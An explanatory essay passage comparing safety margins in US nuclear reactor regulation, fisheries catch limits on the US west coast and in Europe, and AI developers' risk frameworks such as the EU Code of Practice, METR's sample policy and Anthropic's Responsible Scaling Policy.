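The 95% also applies to the computer code's results, and the reactor may behave differently. If the code in the example gave temperatures 100 °F too low, that would cancel the typical 100 °F excess, and the highest run would fall below the true 95th percentile about half the time. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* compares sampling rules with a known 95th percentile from a large set of simulated breaks, and examines how far an imperfect code weakens claims about the real system. The NRC acknowledged in 1988 that nobody could calculate the probability with complete rigour, and asked operators to state their simplifying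 assumptions so that it could judge them.

### Who holds the margin?

The 2,200 °F limit has a margin on each side. One is between the limit and the temperature at which the cladding would fail. The regulator controls this margin because it sets the limit. The other is between the limit and the temperature the operator calculates. The operator controls this margin and can use it up, for example by running the reactor at higher power. Palo Verde's operator calculated a peak of 2,110 °F, which left a margin of 90 °F.

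Here is how a change of method might affect a plant, using invented temperatures.

| | Appendix K | Best estimate plus uncertainty | After a power increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely peak | 1,600 °F | 1,600 °F | 1,700 °F |
| Calculated peak for comparison with the limit | 2,150 °F | 1,900 °F | 2,000 °F |
| Operator's margin | 50 °F | 300 °F | 200 °F |

The new method gives the operator another 250 °F of calculated margin without changing the plant. The operator then uses 100 °F of this to produce more power. The calculated margin is still four times the original, but the fuel would get 100 °F hotter in an accident. Whether that is acceptable depends on how good the new uncertainty estimate is, since the old pessimistic assumptions no longer cover mistakes in it.

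The NRC expected operators to use the margin in this way. In its 1988 notice, it criticized the old rule for restricting some reactors unnecessarily and raising the cost of electricity. One commissioner had asked whether to forbid power increases until the NRC had resolved its other safety questions, since a reactor running at higher power contains more radioactive material that could escape. The NRC decided not to wait, because its staff had found that a 5% increase in power would have a negligible effect on the risk.

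An operator that didn't need more room could keep using Appendix K, and in 2000 the NRC reported that most evaluations still used it. That year the NRC also relaxed Appendix K, letting operators assume less than 102% of licensed power if they showed that their instruments were accurate enough. Suppose a reactor licensed for 3,000 megawatts had passed an analysis at 3,060. With instruments accurate to 0.5%, its licensed power could rise to about 3,045 megawatts, and the same analysis would still cover it. The industry calls this a *measurement uncertainty recapture* uprate.

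This exchange seems fair if the 2% covered only instrument error. But the original rule referred to "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggests that the 2% may also have covered other things that nobody had recorded. In a letter titled *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50*, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety objected that the change also affected margins outside Appendix K, an effect the proposed rule didn't address.

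### The limit itself comes into question

The regulator's margin can shrink even if operators change nothing. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits because research had found further ways in which cladding becomes brittle. Cladding slowly corrodes in normal use and absorbs hydrogen, which speeds up embrittlement in an accident. Cladding that has spent years in a reactor might therefore shatter even if its calculated temperature and oxidation stayed within the old limits. Calculating the temperature more accurately doesn't help, because the error is in the limits.

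The 2014 proposal never became a rule. The commissioners returned the draft to their staff in April 2024, according to the NRC's (2025) response to Ralph Meyer, who had petitioned the agency to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a limit on the number of ruptured fuel rods. An earlier petitioner, Mark Leyse, had challenged the existing rules with data from experiments on bundles of fuel rods, and the NRC rejected his petitions in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*.

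The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would rewrite much of the agency's reactor regulation. Section 50.46 would keep the limit of 2,200 °F. A new section, 50.46a, would require applicants to address the ways cladding degrades, including embrittlement, but would leave the numerical limit to guidance. The draft guidance accepts 2,200 °F as an upper limit and notes that some cladding may need a lower one. Setting the limit in guidance could make it better suited to each kind of fuel. It would also make the regulator's margin easier to change, since the NRC can revise guidance without a new rule and applicants can propose alternatives to it.

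The proposal also admits that nobody has a credible analysis of the forces on a damaged core, so nobody can say exactly how much strength or ductility the cladding needs. The regulator's margin therefore has no reliable value in degrees. The NRC requires some ductility anyway, because even slightly ductile cladding resists shattering.

Another part of the proposal would let operators make some changes to their methods of analysis without the NRC's prior review, provided they first had an acceptable programme for checking their models and quantifying the uncertainty. An operator could then increase its margin by adopting a new method, and the NRC would have to rely more on the quality of the operator's programme. In July the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism" and that he expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end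 of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that a final NRC rule published on 3 November puts two kinds of power increase, measurement uncertainty recapture uprates and the somewhat larger "stretch" uprates, on the fastest of three tracks for contested hearings. The rule applies to proceedings announced from 3 December 2026, so opponents will have less time to argue that a margin covered something besides instrument error.

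## Is a margin still needed when the calculated risk is low?

American reactor operators need the NRC's approval for many changes to their plants, and they can support a request with a *probabilistic risk assessment*. An analyst lists events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or an earthquake. She estimates how often each one happens and how often the safety equipment then fails, and adds up the results. The total for accidents that damage the fuel is the *core damage frequency*. If a change would add only one such accident every few million years, the operator may see no reason to keep a margin.

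The NRC wants both. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174, sets out five principles for such changes:

1. The change meets current regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with *defence in depth*, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
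4. Any increase in risk is small and fits the NRC's safety goals.
5. The operator monitors the effects of the change.

Only the fourth principle comes with numbers.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per year | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change, usually without needing the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
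| More than 1 in 100,000 | Doesn't normally consider it |

The NRC applies limits ten times lower to large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby. It treats all these numbers as approximate.

Under the third principle, a margin is sufficient if the plant meets the approved engineering codes and the criteria in its own safety analysis. An operator can propose a weaker criterion, but it must allow enough for uncertainty in the analysis and data.

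In theory, the NRC could let operators drop every measure that adequate protection doesn't require. It chose a stricter policy because of uncertainty and because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

### A change that passes only the numerical test

Suppose a plant's safety analysis requires its batteries to run essential equipment for four hours if all other power fails. The batteries last 4.5 hours, and the operator wants to connect new equipment that would reduce this to 3.5. The plant's core damage frequency is 3 in 100,000 per year. All these numbers are invented.

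The risk assessment estimates that all other power fails once in 50,000 years, and that in 2% of cases workers take between 3.5 and 4.5 hours to restore it. In those cases the batteries would now run out too early and the fuel would overheat. The change therefore adds

1/50,000 × 0.02 = 1 in 2.5 million

to the yearly core damage frequency, well below the limit of 1 in a million. If one in twenty of these accidents causes a large early release, that increase is 1 in 50 million, which is also below its limit.

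The change still fails the third principle, because 3.5 hours is less than the required four. The operator could ask the NRC to lower the requirement to 3.5 hours, but that would leave no margin if the battery ages or the equipment draws more power than estimated.

### What the probability leaves out

Even if the risk assessment allows for faulty batteries, it covers only the faults that the analyst included. NRC (1999) calls incompleteness the principal weakness of these assessments, because analysts can't identify every threat or model all the ones they identify.

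An analyst can give an uncertain failure rate a range, or repeat the calculation with another model. But Regulatory Guide 1.174 says it is difficult, "if not impossible", to determine how large an unanalysed contribution is. One of its examples is how well the organisation running the plant performs. A badly run maintenance department might leave the batteries partly charged. An extra hour of battery life could then prevent an accident, even if nobody had anticipated the undercharging.

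The chance that an assessment missed something matters more as the calculated risk gets smaller. Suppose an assessment gives a risk of 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that it missed something important and the real risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 900,000, eleven times the calculated figure. Better equipment might cut the calculated risk to 1 in a billion, but the overall risk would still be about 1 in a million. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* makes the related point that, for people outside a field, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk.

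The 1% probability that this example gives the missing part is a guess, and nobody has data that would improve it much. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need safety factors for dangers that can't be assigned a meaningful probability. They think that in most applications, uncertainty prevents a risk assessment from giving an objective probability of failure. But they value risk assessments for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure helps, so they want engineers to use both.

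A safety factor is one of several ways to protect against unlisted dangers. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the literature on safety engineering and sorted them into four groups:

- inherently safe design, such as using a coolant that can't burn
- safety reserves, which include safety factors
- safe fail, such as train brakes that come on when their air supply is lost
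- procedural safeguards, such as training and inspections

They argue that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain these methods. For example, a coolant that can't burn prevents coolant fires from every cause, including causes nobody listed.

### Why the layers have to be separate

A margin makes one layer of protection stronger than it needs to be, while defence in depth adds more layers. The NRC counts four layers for a reactor: a design that withstands hazards, systems that prevent core damage, a containment that holds in the radioactive material, and measures that protect the public, such as evacuation.

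The benefit of several layers doesn't always appear in the calculated risk. Suppose plant A has a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year and a containment that fails in a tenth of accidents. Plant B has a core damage frequency of 1 in a million per year and no containment. Both have a calculated release frequency of 1 in a million per year.

Suppose both analysts missed a hazard that damages the core once in 100,000 years. Plant A's release frequency doubles to once in 500,000 years, but plant B's rises elevenfold to about once in 90,000 years. Hansson makes the same point about the *Titanic*, whose watertight compartments did not justify carrying too few lifeboats. Plant A's advantage disappears, however, if whatever damages the core also breaks the containment.

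For this reason the NRC asks operators to assess each layer rather than rely on the risk assessment alone. It also restricts how they combine changes in one request. An operator shouldn't offset a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a leaking steam generator tube, with a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes.

### The case against a separate margin

A margin that isn't tied to a probability can waste money. Suppose that for $10 million an operator could either thicken a pipe, which would reduce the core damage frequency by 1 in 100 million, or install another generator, which would reduce it by 1 in 200,000. The generator's reduction is 500 times as large, but an operator couldn't learn this from a rule about pipe thickness. The NRC accepted part of this argument in a 1995 policy statement, which called for using risk assessments to reduce unnecessary conservatism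 and, where appropriate, to support additional requirements.

A generous margin can also distract from a larger risk elsewhere. A plant might have two emergency pumps, each able to deliver twice the necessary flow. Each fails to start 1 time in 100, so if they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But they share a power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, which makes the chance of losing both about eleven times as high, and larger pumps wouldn't reduce it. A risk assessment that included the power supply would show the problem. A review of defence in depth should find it too, since the NRC tells operators to look for single causes that could disable several components.

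Another complaint is that nobody can say how much margin is sufficient. In 2016 the NRC's commissioners indicated that their staff should not develop a formal, agency-wide test for adequate defence in depth. When the staff drafted the current guide, the industry association NEI objected that the draft's list of "factors" might be too prescriptive, according to comments published by the NRC. The final guide lists seven "considerations" and sets no pass mark. An operator and a regulator can therefore disagree about a margin and have no calculation to settle it.

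### Could the margin itself be a probability?

Stating the margin as a probability of failure can remove the vagueness, as engineers can do with the reliability index for buildings. Suppose a containment would burst at about 10 bar, with a standard deviation of 1 bar, and an accident would produce about 5 bar, with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar. If both follow normal distributions, the chance of bursting in an accident is about 1 in 260,000.

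A change to the plant then raises the expected pressure to 6 bar. If the design limit is 6.5 bar, the plant still passes, but the chance of bursting has risen about 45-fold, to 1 in 5,800. Someone who checked only the limit, without calculating the probability, would not see how much protection had been lost.

But this probability depends on the tails of the two distributions, which engineers have rarely measured. It also covers only the failures that the model includes, so it can't compensate for those the model omits. If the NRC multiplied this probability by the frequency of accidents and considered only the product, the third principle would become part of the fourth. Vrouwenvelder's *Reliability based structural design* notes that a probabilistic approach should in principle cover every uncertainty, but that structural engineers still design separately for robustness.

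The NRC could also put a margin on the risk limit. Regulatory Guide 1.174 mentions stricter numerical limits as one way to deal with an incomplete assessment. If the assessment leaves out about half of the risk, halving the limit would compensate for the omission. But this approach requires a rough estimate of how much risk is missing.

### Floods and cliff edges

In 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The wave was much higher than the plant's designers had allowed for, and it flooded emergency generators and electrical panels. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down. Having several generators helped little because the water reached most of them at once.

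Engineers call it a *cliff-edge effect* when a slight increase in a hazard causes a sudden loss of protection. Suppose a sea wall keeps out waves of up to 10 metres, and all of a plant's generators are in a basement behind it. A wave of 9.9 metres does no harm, but one of 10.1 metres disables every generator. Analysts estimate that a wave will exceed 10 metres once in 100,000 years and 12 metres once in a million. By these estimates, raising the wall by 2 metres would cut the risk of losing every generator tenfold, as would adding a spare generator on a nearby hill that fails 1 time in 10.

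The two measures are equally good only if the estimates are right. If waves exceed 10 metres once in 500 years and 12 metres once in 1,000, the plant with the higher wall loses power once in 1,000 years, and the plant with the spare generator once in 5,000. The higher wall helps only against waves between 10 and 12 metres, while the generator on the hill helps against any wave that doesn't reach it.

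Fukushima is evidence against relying on a low calculated risk, and also against relying on a margin alone. An ordinary margin on the design tsunami height would probably not have been enough. A risk assessment could have helped if it had included large tsunamis and the possibility of all the generators failing together.

### Do the NRC's reforms keep the requirement?

The NRC's Part 53 is a new set of rules for licensing reactors that operators can choose instead of the older ones. It has an effective date of 29 April 2026 (American Action Forum, *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, 2026). According to the law firm K&L Gates in *Navigating Nuclear: What Part 53 Previews For Future Rulemakings* (2026), risk assessment is central to Part 53 but mostly had a supporting role under the older rules. Applicants also propose their own measures of risk.

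Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) says that new reactors licensed under the framework must provide defence in depth as well as meet its risk measures. The requirement for margins seems looser, since Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* describes the rule as mandating defence in depth "with flexible safety margins".

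The NRC's July 2026 proposal to rewrite its older reactor rules also keeps both requirements, according to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 2026). But the draft guidance would make the analysis depend on how often an event is likely to start an accident.

| Frequency of the initiating event | What the operator must do |
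|---|---|
| At least once in 10,000 years | Use traditional cautious methods |
| Between once in 10,000 and once in a million years | Use realistic methods, justify the margins and defence in depth, and address cliff-edge effects |
| Less than once in a million years | Nothing, unless another regulation requires it |

For the rarest events, a low calculated frequency would remove the need to show a margin. The NRC would allow for some uncertainty by using the upper 95% confidence bound on the frequency. If the best estimate for a flood were once in 3 million years and the upper bound once in 500,000, the operator would still have to analyse it. Some cutoff is necessary, since nobody can analyse every conceivable event. But if the records of past floods are misleading, the upper bound may be wrong too, and the plant could lack protection it needs.

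The proposal would also let operators approve more changes themselves. The increase in core damage frequency would have to be below 1 in 2 million per year, and the increase in large early releases below 1 in 20 million. The battery change meets both limits. If it also kept sufficient margins and defence in depth and met the rule's other conditions, the operator could make it without asking the NRC. The operator would then be the first to judge whether 3.5 hours was enough.

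The committee found that the draft guidance covered the numerical limits in detail but included little on how to make that judgement. Operators would mainly have to document and justify how they had maintained margins and defence in depth. The committee recommended that the NRC focus on these justifications in its early audits and inspections, and revise the guidance if necessary.

The committee also questioned a statement in the draft guidance that a reactor complying with the older rules automatically has adequate defence in depth. Those rules reflect experience with large water-cooled reactors, and new designs with other coolants may fail in other ways. It therefore suggested a separate assessment for those designs.

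In November 2026 the NRC published a rule that would limit the committee to the reviews required by law and focus it on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule would take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC received significant objections. The committee would lose its authority to recommend new rules and receive a response within 90 days, though the commissioners could still ask it to study a particular question.

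## How do fishing limits turn scientific uncertainty into a buffer?

Unlike the NRC, American fisheries managers have a formula for how much margin is enough, and it gives a larger margin when scientists know less about the fish.

Since 2006, federal law has required a yearly catch limit for each managed *stock*, a population of fish that managers treat as a unit. Eight regional councils recommend the limits to the National Marine Fisheries Service (NOAA Fisheries), which has to approve them. The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which covers the west coast, describes three limits for each stock in its *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026). They are shown here with the 2025 figures for Pacific cod.

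| Limit | Pacific cod | What it means | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfishing limit | 3,200 tonnes | The catch from fishing at the rate that should give the largest sustainable yield | The council, on its scientific committee's advice |
| Acceptable biological catch | 1,926 tonnes | The overfishing limit, reduced for scientific uncertainty | The scientific committee, using a level of risk the council chooses |
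| Annual catch limit | 1,600 tonnes | The same or lower, for other reasons such as imperfect control of the fishery | The council |

Managers can be uncertain both about how many fish people can safely take (scientific uncertainty) and about whether they can keep the catch to the limit they chose (*management uncertainty*). Ocean Conservancy's *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025) describes a case where NOAA Fisheries failed to close a fishery on time, and unsustainable fishing continued for nearly a month. A better estimate of the stock would not have prevented this. To allow for management uncertainty, some councils also set an *annual catch target* below the annual limit. In the western Pacific, federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile base corrective measures on this target when a council uses one.

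For most of its stocks, the Pacific council leaves out the second buffer and sets the annual limit equal to the acceptable biological catch, according to a report its staff wrote with federal officials (Pacific Fishery Management Council, 2025). West coast catches exceeded an annual limit only six times from 2011 to 2024, across about 40 stocks and groups of stocks, so a second buffer may add little there.

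### The formula

The Pacific council's rule is

acceptable biological catch = overfishing limit × exp(zσ)

where σ measures how uncertain the overfishing limit is. The rule treats the true limit as lognormal, with the scientists' estimate as its median, and σ is the standard deviation of its logarithm. The council chooses the chance it will accept that the catch exceeds the true limit, and z is the point on the standard normal distribution with that probability below it. At 50%, z is zero and there is no buffer. At 45%, z is −0.126, so a σ of 0.5 gives exp(−0.063), or 94% of the overfishing limit.

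| Accepted chance of overfishing | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 94% | 88% | 78% |
| 40% | 88% | 78% | 60% |

Pacific cod's acceptable catch is 60% of its overfishing limit, which matches a σ of 2 and an accepted 40% chance of overfishing. As safety factors, the buffers in the table range from 1.06 to 1.66, far below the factors of 10 that toxicologists use.

The formula separates a scientific question from a policy choice. The scientific committee estimates σ, and the council decides how much risk to take, up to a maximum of 45%. The council can't use its choice to raise the catch above what the committee considers acceptable.

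### Measuring σ from past assessments

Scientists estimate the size of a fish stock with a statistical model that uses catches, surveys and the ages and lengths of fish. The model also calculates a margin of error, which assumes that the model's structure is right. When data are poor, scientists have to fix more of the model's values in advance, which can make the calculated error smaller for the stocks they know least about.

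In *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011) instead measured how much successive assessments of the same stock disagreed. They collected 81 assessments of 17 well-studied west coast stocks. For Pacific whiting, estimates of the 1985 spawning stock ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes across 15 assessments, as the data, models and scientists changed.

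For each stock and year, Ralston and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the estimates and measured how far each estimate was from that average. Pooling the results over all 17 stocks gave a σ of 0.36, equivalent to an error of about 37%. The errors calculated by the models averaged only 18%. For the shortspine thornyhead, a bottom-dwelling fish, the latest model's calculated error was just 9%, among the lowest of any stock, yet the stock's assessments disagreed the most. New information about which fish the gear catches had greatly changed the estimate.

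Ralston and colleagues call 0.36 a lower bound because it leaves out errors in forecasting the stock and in estimating the best fishing rate. Successive assessments also reuse much of the same data, so they can give similar results that are all wrong in the same direction. The formula doesn't correct for this shared bias. If estimates of the overfishing limit were typically 20% too high, a buffer meant to allow a 45% chance of overfishing would allow about 59% when σ is 0.5.

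*Estimating among assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019) addressed part of the omission by comparing projected overfishing limits instead of past stock sizes. The council adopted new values of σ that year. Its recent limits imply a σ slightly above 0.5 for recently assessed stocks, if the accepted chance of overfishing is 45%.

### Poorly known stocks and old assessments

When Ralston and colleagues wrote, scientists had assessed fewer than 30% of the roughly 90 species in the council's groundfish plan. Most stocks therefore had no series of assessments to compare. The scientific committee doubled σ for stocks with moderate data and quadrupled it for those with poor data. It is sensible to use a larger σ when data are poorer, but the multiples of two and four are round numbers, like the factors of ten used in toxicology.

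Starting with the 2021 limits, the committee has also raised σ for each year that passes after an assessment, because a forecast becomes less reliable as it ages. Cowcod, a rockfish, has the same overfishing limit of 111 tonnes in 2025, 2027 and 2028, but its acceptable catch falls from 77 tonnes to 74 and then 73. The council's staff found no other council with a formal rule of this kind.

A growing buffer resembles a penalty default, since a new assessment can shrink it. But the council and the government decide which stocks to assess, so fishers can't simply pay for a study as a pesticide company can. In September 2025, the council's fishing advisers objected when the committee applied a revised formula that raised σ further for some stocks with high death rates (Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Advisory Subpanel Report on Adopt Stock Assessments* (2025)). They said the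 council's guidelines did not clearly set out the change.

### The European reference points

In the north-east Atlantic, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on catches. It applies a similar formula to the size of the stock instead of the catch. ICES first sets a danger level, called Blim, below which the stock may not produce enough young. For example, Blim may be the smallest spawning stock from which scientists have seen a recovery. The *precautionary reference point*, Bpa, is higher:

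Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

The 1.645 means that when scientists estimate the stock to be exactly at Bpa, there is a 5% chance that it is below Blim. With the default σ of 0.20, Bpa is 1.39 times Blim. For whiting in waters including the Celtic Sea, ICES (2025) sets Blim at 36,571 tonnes and Bpa at 50,818 tonnes, and also uses the higher figure as the trigger for reducing the fishing rate. For northern hake, ICES uses a stock-specific σ of 0.147, so Bpa is only 1.27 times Blim.

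The 5% and 45% chances are not directly comparable because they refer to different events. The American rule allows up to a 45% chance of taking more than the best sustainable catch this year, while the European rule allows up to a 5% chance that the stock is already in danger. The European margin also depends on a small σ. If European assessments varied as much as those on the American west coast, a σ of 0.36 would require a ratio of 1.81, and the usual 1.39 would leave an 18% chance of being below the danger level. However, Ralston and colleagues warn that their σ may not apply elsewhere.

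ICES also uses simulations to find the highest fishing rate that keeps the spawning stock above Blim with 95% probability. For hake this is 0.54 a year, well above the 0.24 that gives the best long-term catch, so the precaution doesn't reduce that catch. For whiting, ICES had to cap the rate at 0.375 to meet the safety condition.

Governments can ignore the advice. Northeast Arctic cod was below Bpa but above Blim in 2025, according to Norway's Institute of Marine Research (2025), and that year's quota was higher than the scientists had advised. By contrast, an American council can't recommend an annual limit above the acceptable biological catch.

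### Do the buffers prevent overfishing?

National records look encouraging. At the end of 2024, 23 of the 372 American fish stocks with a known status were subject to overfishing, or about 6% (NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024*). The figure in a 2018 report was 30 of 317, or 9% (New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. Says Number of Overfished Fish Stocks at All-Time Low*, 2018). About 91% of stocks stayed within their annual limits in 2024.

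These figures are only weak evidence of what the buffers themselves achieved. Councils introduced buffers together with firm catch limits and corrective measures, and any of these could have reduced overfishing. For many stocks, NOAA Fisheries also checks for overfishing by comparing the catch with the *estimated* overfishing limit. If the catch stays within the buffered limit, the stock passes this test even if the estimate is far too high. A later assessment may reveal the mistake, as happened in 2024 with spiny lobster in Puerto Rico and golden tilefish off the mid-Atlantic coast.

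Recovery has been less impressive. Ocean Conservancy's *Drifting Off Course* (2026) reports that 52 stocks had recovered by 2025 but 42 were still overfished, meaning their populations were too small. It cites a NOAA analysis in which 65% of stocks in rebuilding plans had flat or falling populations. Warming seas, disease or damaged habitat can also keep a stock small, and a buffer on the catch doesn't remove those causes.

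Revisions to an estimate can also be much larger than the buffer. The overfishing limit for sablefish, one of the west coast's most fully used stocks, was 39,085 tonnes in 2025, and the buffer set the permitted catch 6.5% below that. The limit calculated for 2027 is 14,935 tonnes, a fall of 62%. Part of this fall may reflect a real decline in the stock, but if the 2025 estimate was far too high, the buffer offered almost no protection.

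### What the buffers cost

West coast fishers have lost a great deal of permitted catch, mostly for reasons other than the buffer. Between 2020 and 2025, the annual limit fell by 58% for canary rockfish and by 68% for shortspine thornyhead. The council's staff attribute the declines partly to new assessments and partly to the σ that grows as an assessment ages. For the thornyhead, the 2025 overfishing limit was 940 tonnes and the annual limit was 815 tonnes, so without a buffer in 2025 the annual limit would still have fallen by about 63%.

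Many buffers don't directly reduce the catch, because fishers don't reach the limits. In 2024 they caught less than half of the annual limit for 31 of 42 west coast stocks and groups of stocks. The indirect effect can be larger, because several species swim together and a boat that uses up its quota for one may have to stop fishing for the rest. In 2015 one large haul of canary rockfish put a vessel so far over its quota that it couldn't fish in its part of the fishery until 2017. A 2015 assessment had supported higher limits, but the council's rules didn't let it raise them partway through a two-year cycle.

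Federal guidelines let councils phase in a sudden cut over up to three years, as long as the catch never exceeds the overfishing limit. In effect, the council accepts a smaller buffer in exchange for more stable catches. For sablefish in 2027, this would allow at most 971 extra tonnes, which would offset little of a cut of more than 22,000 tonnes.

### Is a 45% chance of overfishing precautionary?

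Accepting a 45% chance of overfishing is hardly cautious in the ordinary sense. Ralston and colleagues mention a stricter American method for marine mammals, which starts from the 20th percentile of the latest population estimate instead of the middle.

The usual defence is that one year of overfishing does limited damage. The overfishing limit marks the best long-term catch, and a stock doesn't collapse as soon as catches exceed it. Scientists can reassess the stock and lower the limit before the population falls too far. The 45% figure is also a maximum, and several other councils use 40% or less, although the North Pacific council allows up to 49%.

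This defence is weaker when an error lasts. In a simple textbook model, fishing at *f* times the best rate gives a long-run catch of *f*(2 − *f*) times the maximum, and the stock dies out when *f* reaches 2. Suppose σ is 0.5 and nobody corrects the original error.

| Accepted chance of overfishing | Permitted share of the estimated limit | Chance that the stock dies out | Average long-run catch, as a share of the maximum |
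|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no buffer) | 100% | 8% | 77% |
| 45% | 94% | 7% | 79% |
| 40% | 88% | 5% | 80% |
| 20% | 66% | 1% | 79% |
| 5% | 44% | 0.1% | 68% |

In this model, reducing the accepted chance from 45% to 20% makes extinction much less likely and leaves the average long-run catch about the same, because a larger stock produces more fish. But fishers would have to take a 30% cut immediately and wait for the benefit. Regular assessments would lower the risk in every row, so the case for a large buffer is strongest for stocks that scientists seldom assess.

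In 2025, the Pacific council's staff examined raising the maximum accepted chance from 45% to 49.9%, to give fishers more catch. The maximum was still 45% in April 2026. At 49.9%, the formula would permit a catch of 99.9% of the overfishing limit when σ is 0.5 and 99.5% when σ is 2, so the buffer would almost disappear even for the stocks that scientists know least about.

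## What margins do AI rules and developers already use?

Fisheries councils calculate a margin from a stated uncertainty and level of risk. The EU's guidance for developers of advanced AI also requires a margin, but gives no formula or number for it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, guidance that experts finished drafting in July 2025, covers models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. Its chapter on safety and security covers only models that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping people make weapons or attack computer networks.

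A developer first divides each risk into tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the current model. For cyberattacks, a lower tier might be a model that helps a skilled attacker work faster, and a higher one a model that can carry out the whole attack alone. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, this margin has to suit the risk and allow for uncertainty about three things:

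- the source of the risk, since a model may become more capable after the developer tests it
- the assessment, since testers may have failed to bring out the most the model can do, or similar assessments may have been wrong before
- the safeguards, since users may find a way around them

Unlike the toxicologists' formula, the Code gives no value for each uncertainty and no method for combining them. A developer that allowed a factor of 2 for each of the three uncertainties could multiply them to get 8, or argue for a smaller factor because all three are unlikely to go wrong at once. The Code also accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate". These can't be divided by a number, so a developer that used them would need another kind of margin, such as treating every moderate risk as a high one.

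The Code also includes a time margin. Developers must act when they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, and must estimate when their models will reach the next tier.

Before a developer puts a model on the market, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify accepting the risks, give details of the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. A paragraph of prose would probably satisfy the wording about margins.

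### The Code's legal standing

The Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as operational guidance for meeting the Act's requirements. Following the Code helps a developer show that it complies with the Act, but under the Code's own terms this isn't conclusive evidence. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show this in some other way. In mid-2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it intended to sign. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI had committed to the Code and that Meta had refused, citing legal uncertainties.

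The AI Office can enforce the Act's rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for those already on the market, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). If the office thinks a margin is too small, it has to argue that the margin wasn't appropriate for the risk, because there is no required figure like the safety factor of 1.5 for aircraft. The developer will usually know more about the model than the office does.

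### A framework that developers can copy

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a sample policy for developers to adapt. It draws mainly on the Code, and its passage on margins repeats the same three uncertainties. It suggests that a developer might use past cases to estimate how far testers fall short, and might consider the probability that someone gets around a safeguard. It gives no figure for the margin.

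METR uses numbers to define some of its tiers. A model reaches the tier for cyberattacks if it can solve, half the time, problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A developer could add a safety factor of 2 by acting when the model reaches the same success rate on four-hour problems. But METR warns that test scores have no clear relation to real-world harm, so halving the hours wouldn't necessarily halve the danger.

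The sample policy also limits how far a model can advance between tests. It suggests quick tests each time the model's "effective compute" (explained below) doubles, after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools. With more frequent tests, the margin has to cover less progress between them.

The Code allows lighter assessment for a model that is as safe as an earlier one. In METR's version, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one, apart from a negligible error, and the developer also applies its safety margins to this comparison. METR requires the earlier model to have gone through a full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code came out. Without this requirement, a developer could compare each model with the one just before it, and many negligible increases might add up to a large one.

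### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic once stated a margin as a number. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined levels of dangerous ability and required stronger protections at each. The company promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level before the protections for it were ready. But a model becomes more capable as training continues, and thorough tests take time, so it could reach that level between tests.

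Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger when a model was still somewhat below the level of concern. It repeated them every three months and after every fourfold rise in *effective compute*. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation that would have produced an equally capable model if training methods had not improved. If a new method halves the computation needed, a model trained that way with 50 units has an effective compute of 100.

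Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, so if a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, the tests should trigger at 100. In the worst case, a model passes the tests at 99 units and the next test comes at 396, well past the trigger but still below 600. Training can then continue by another factor of about 1.5, to just under 600, while the tests run.

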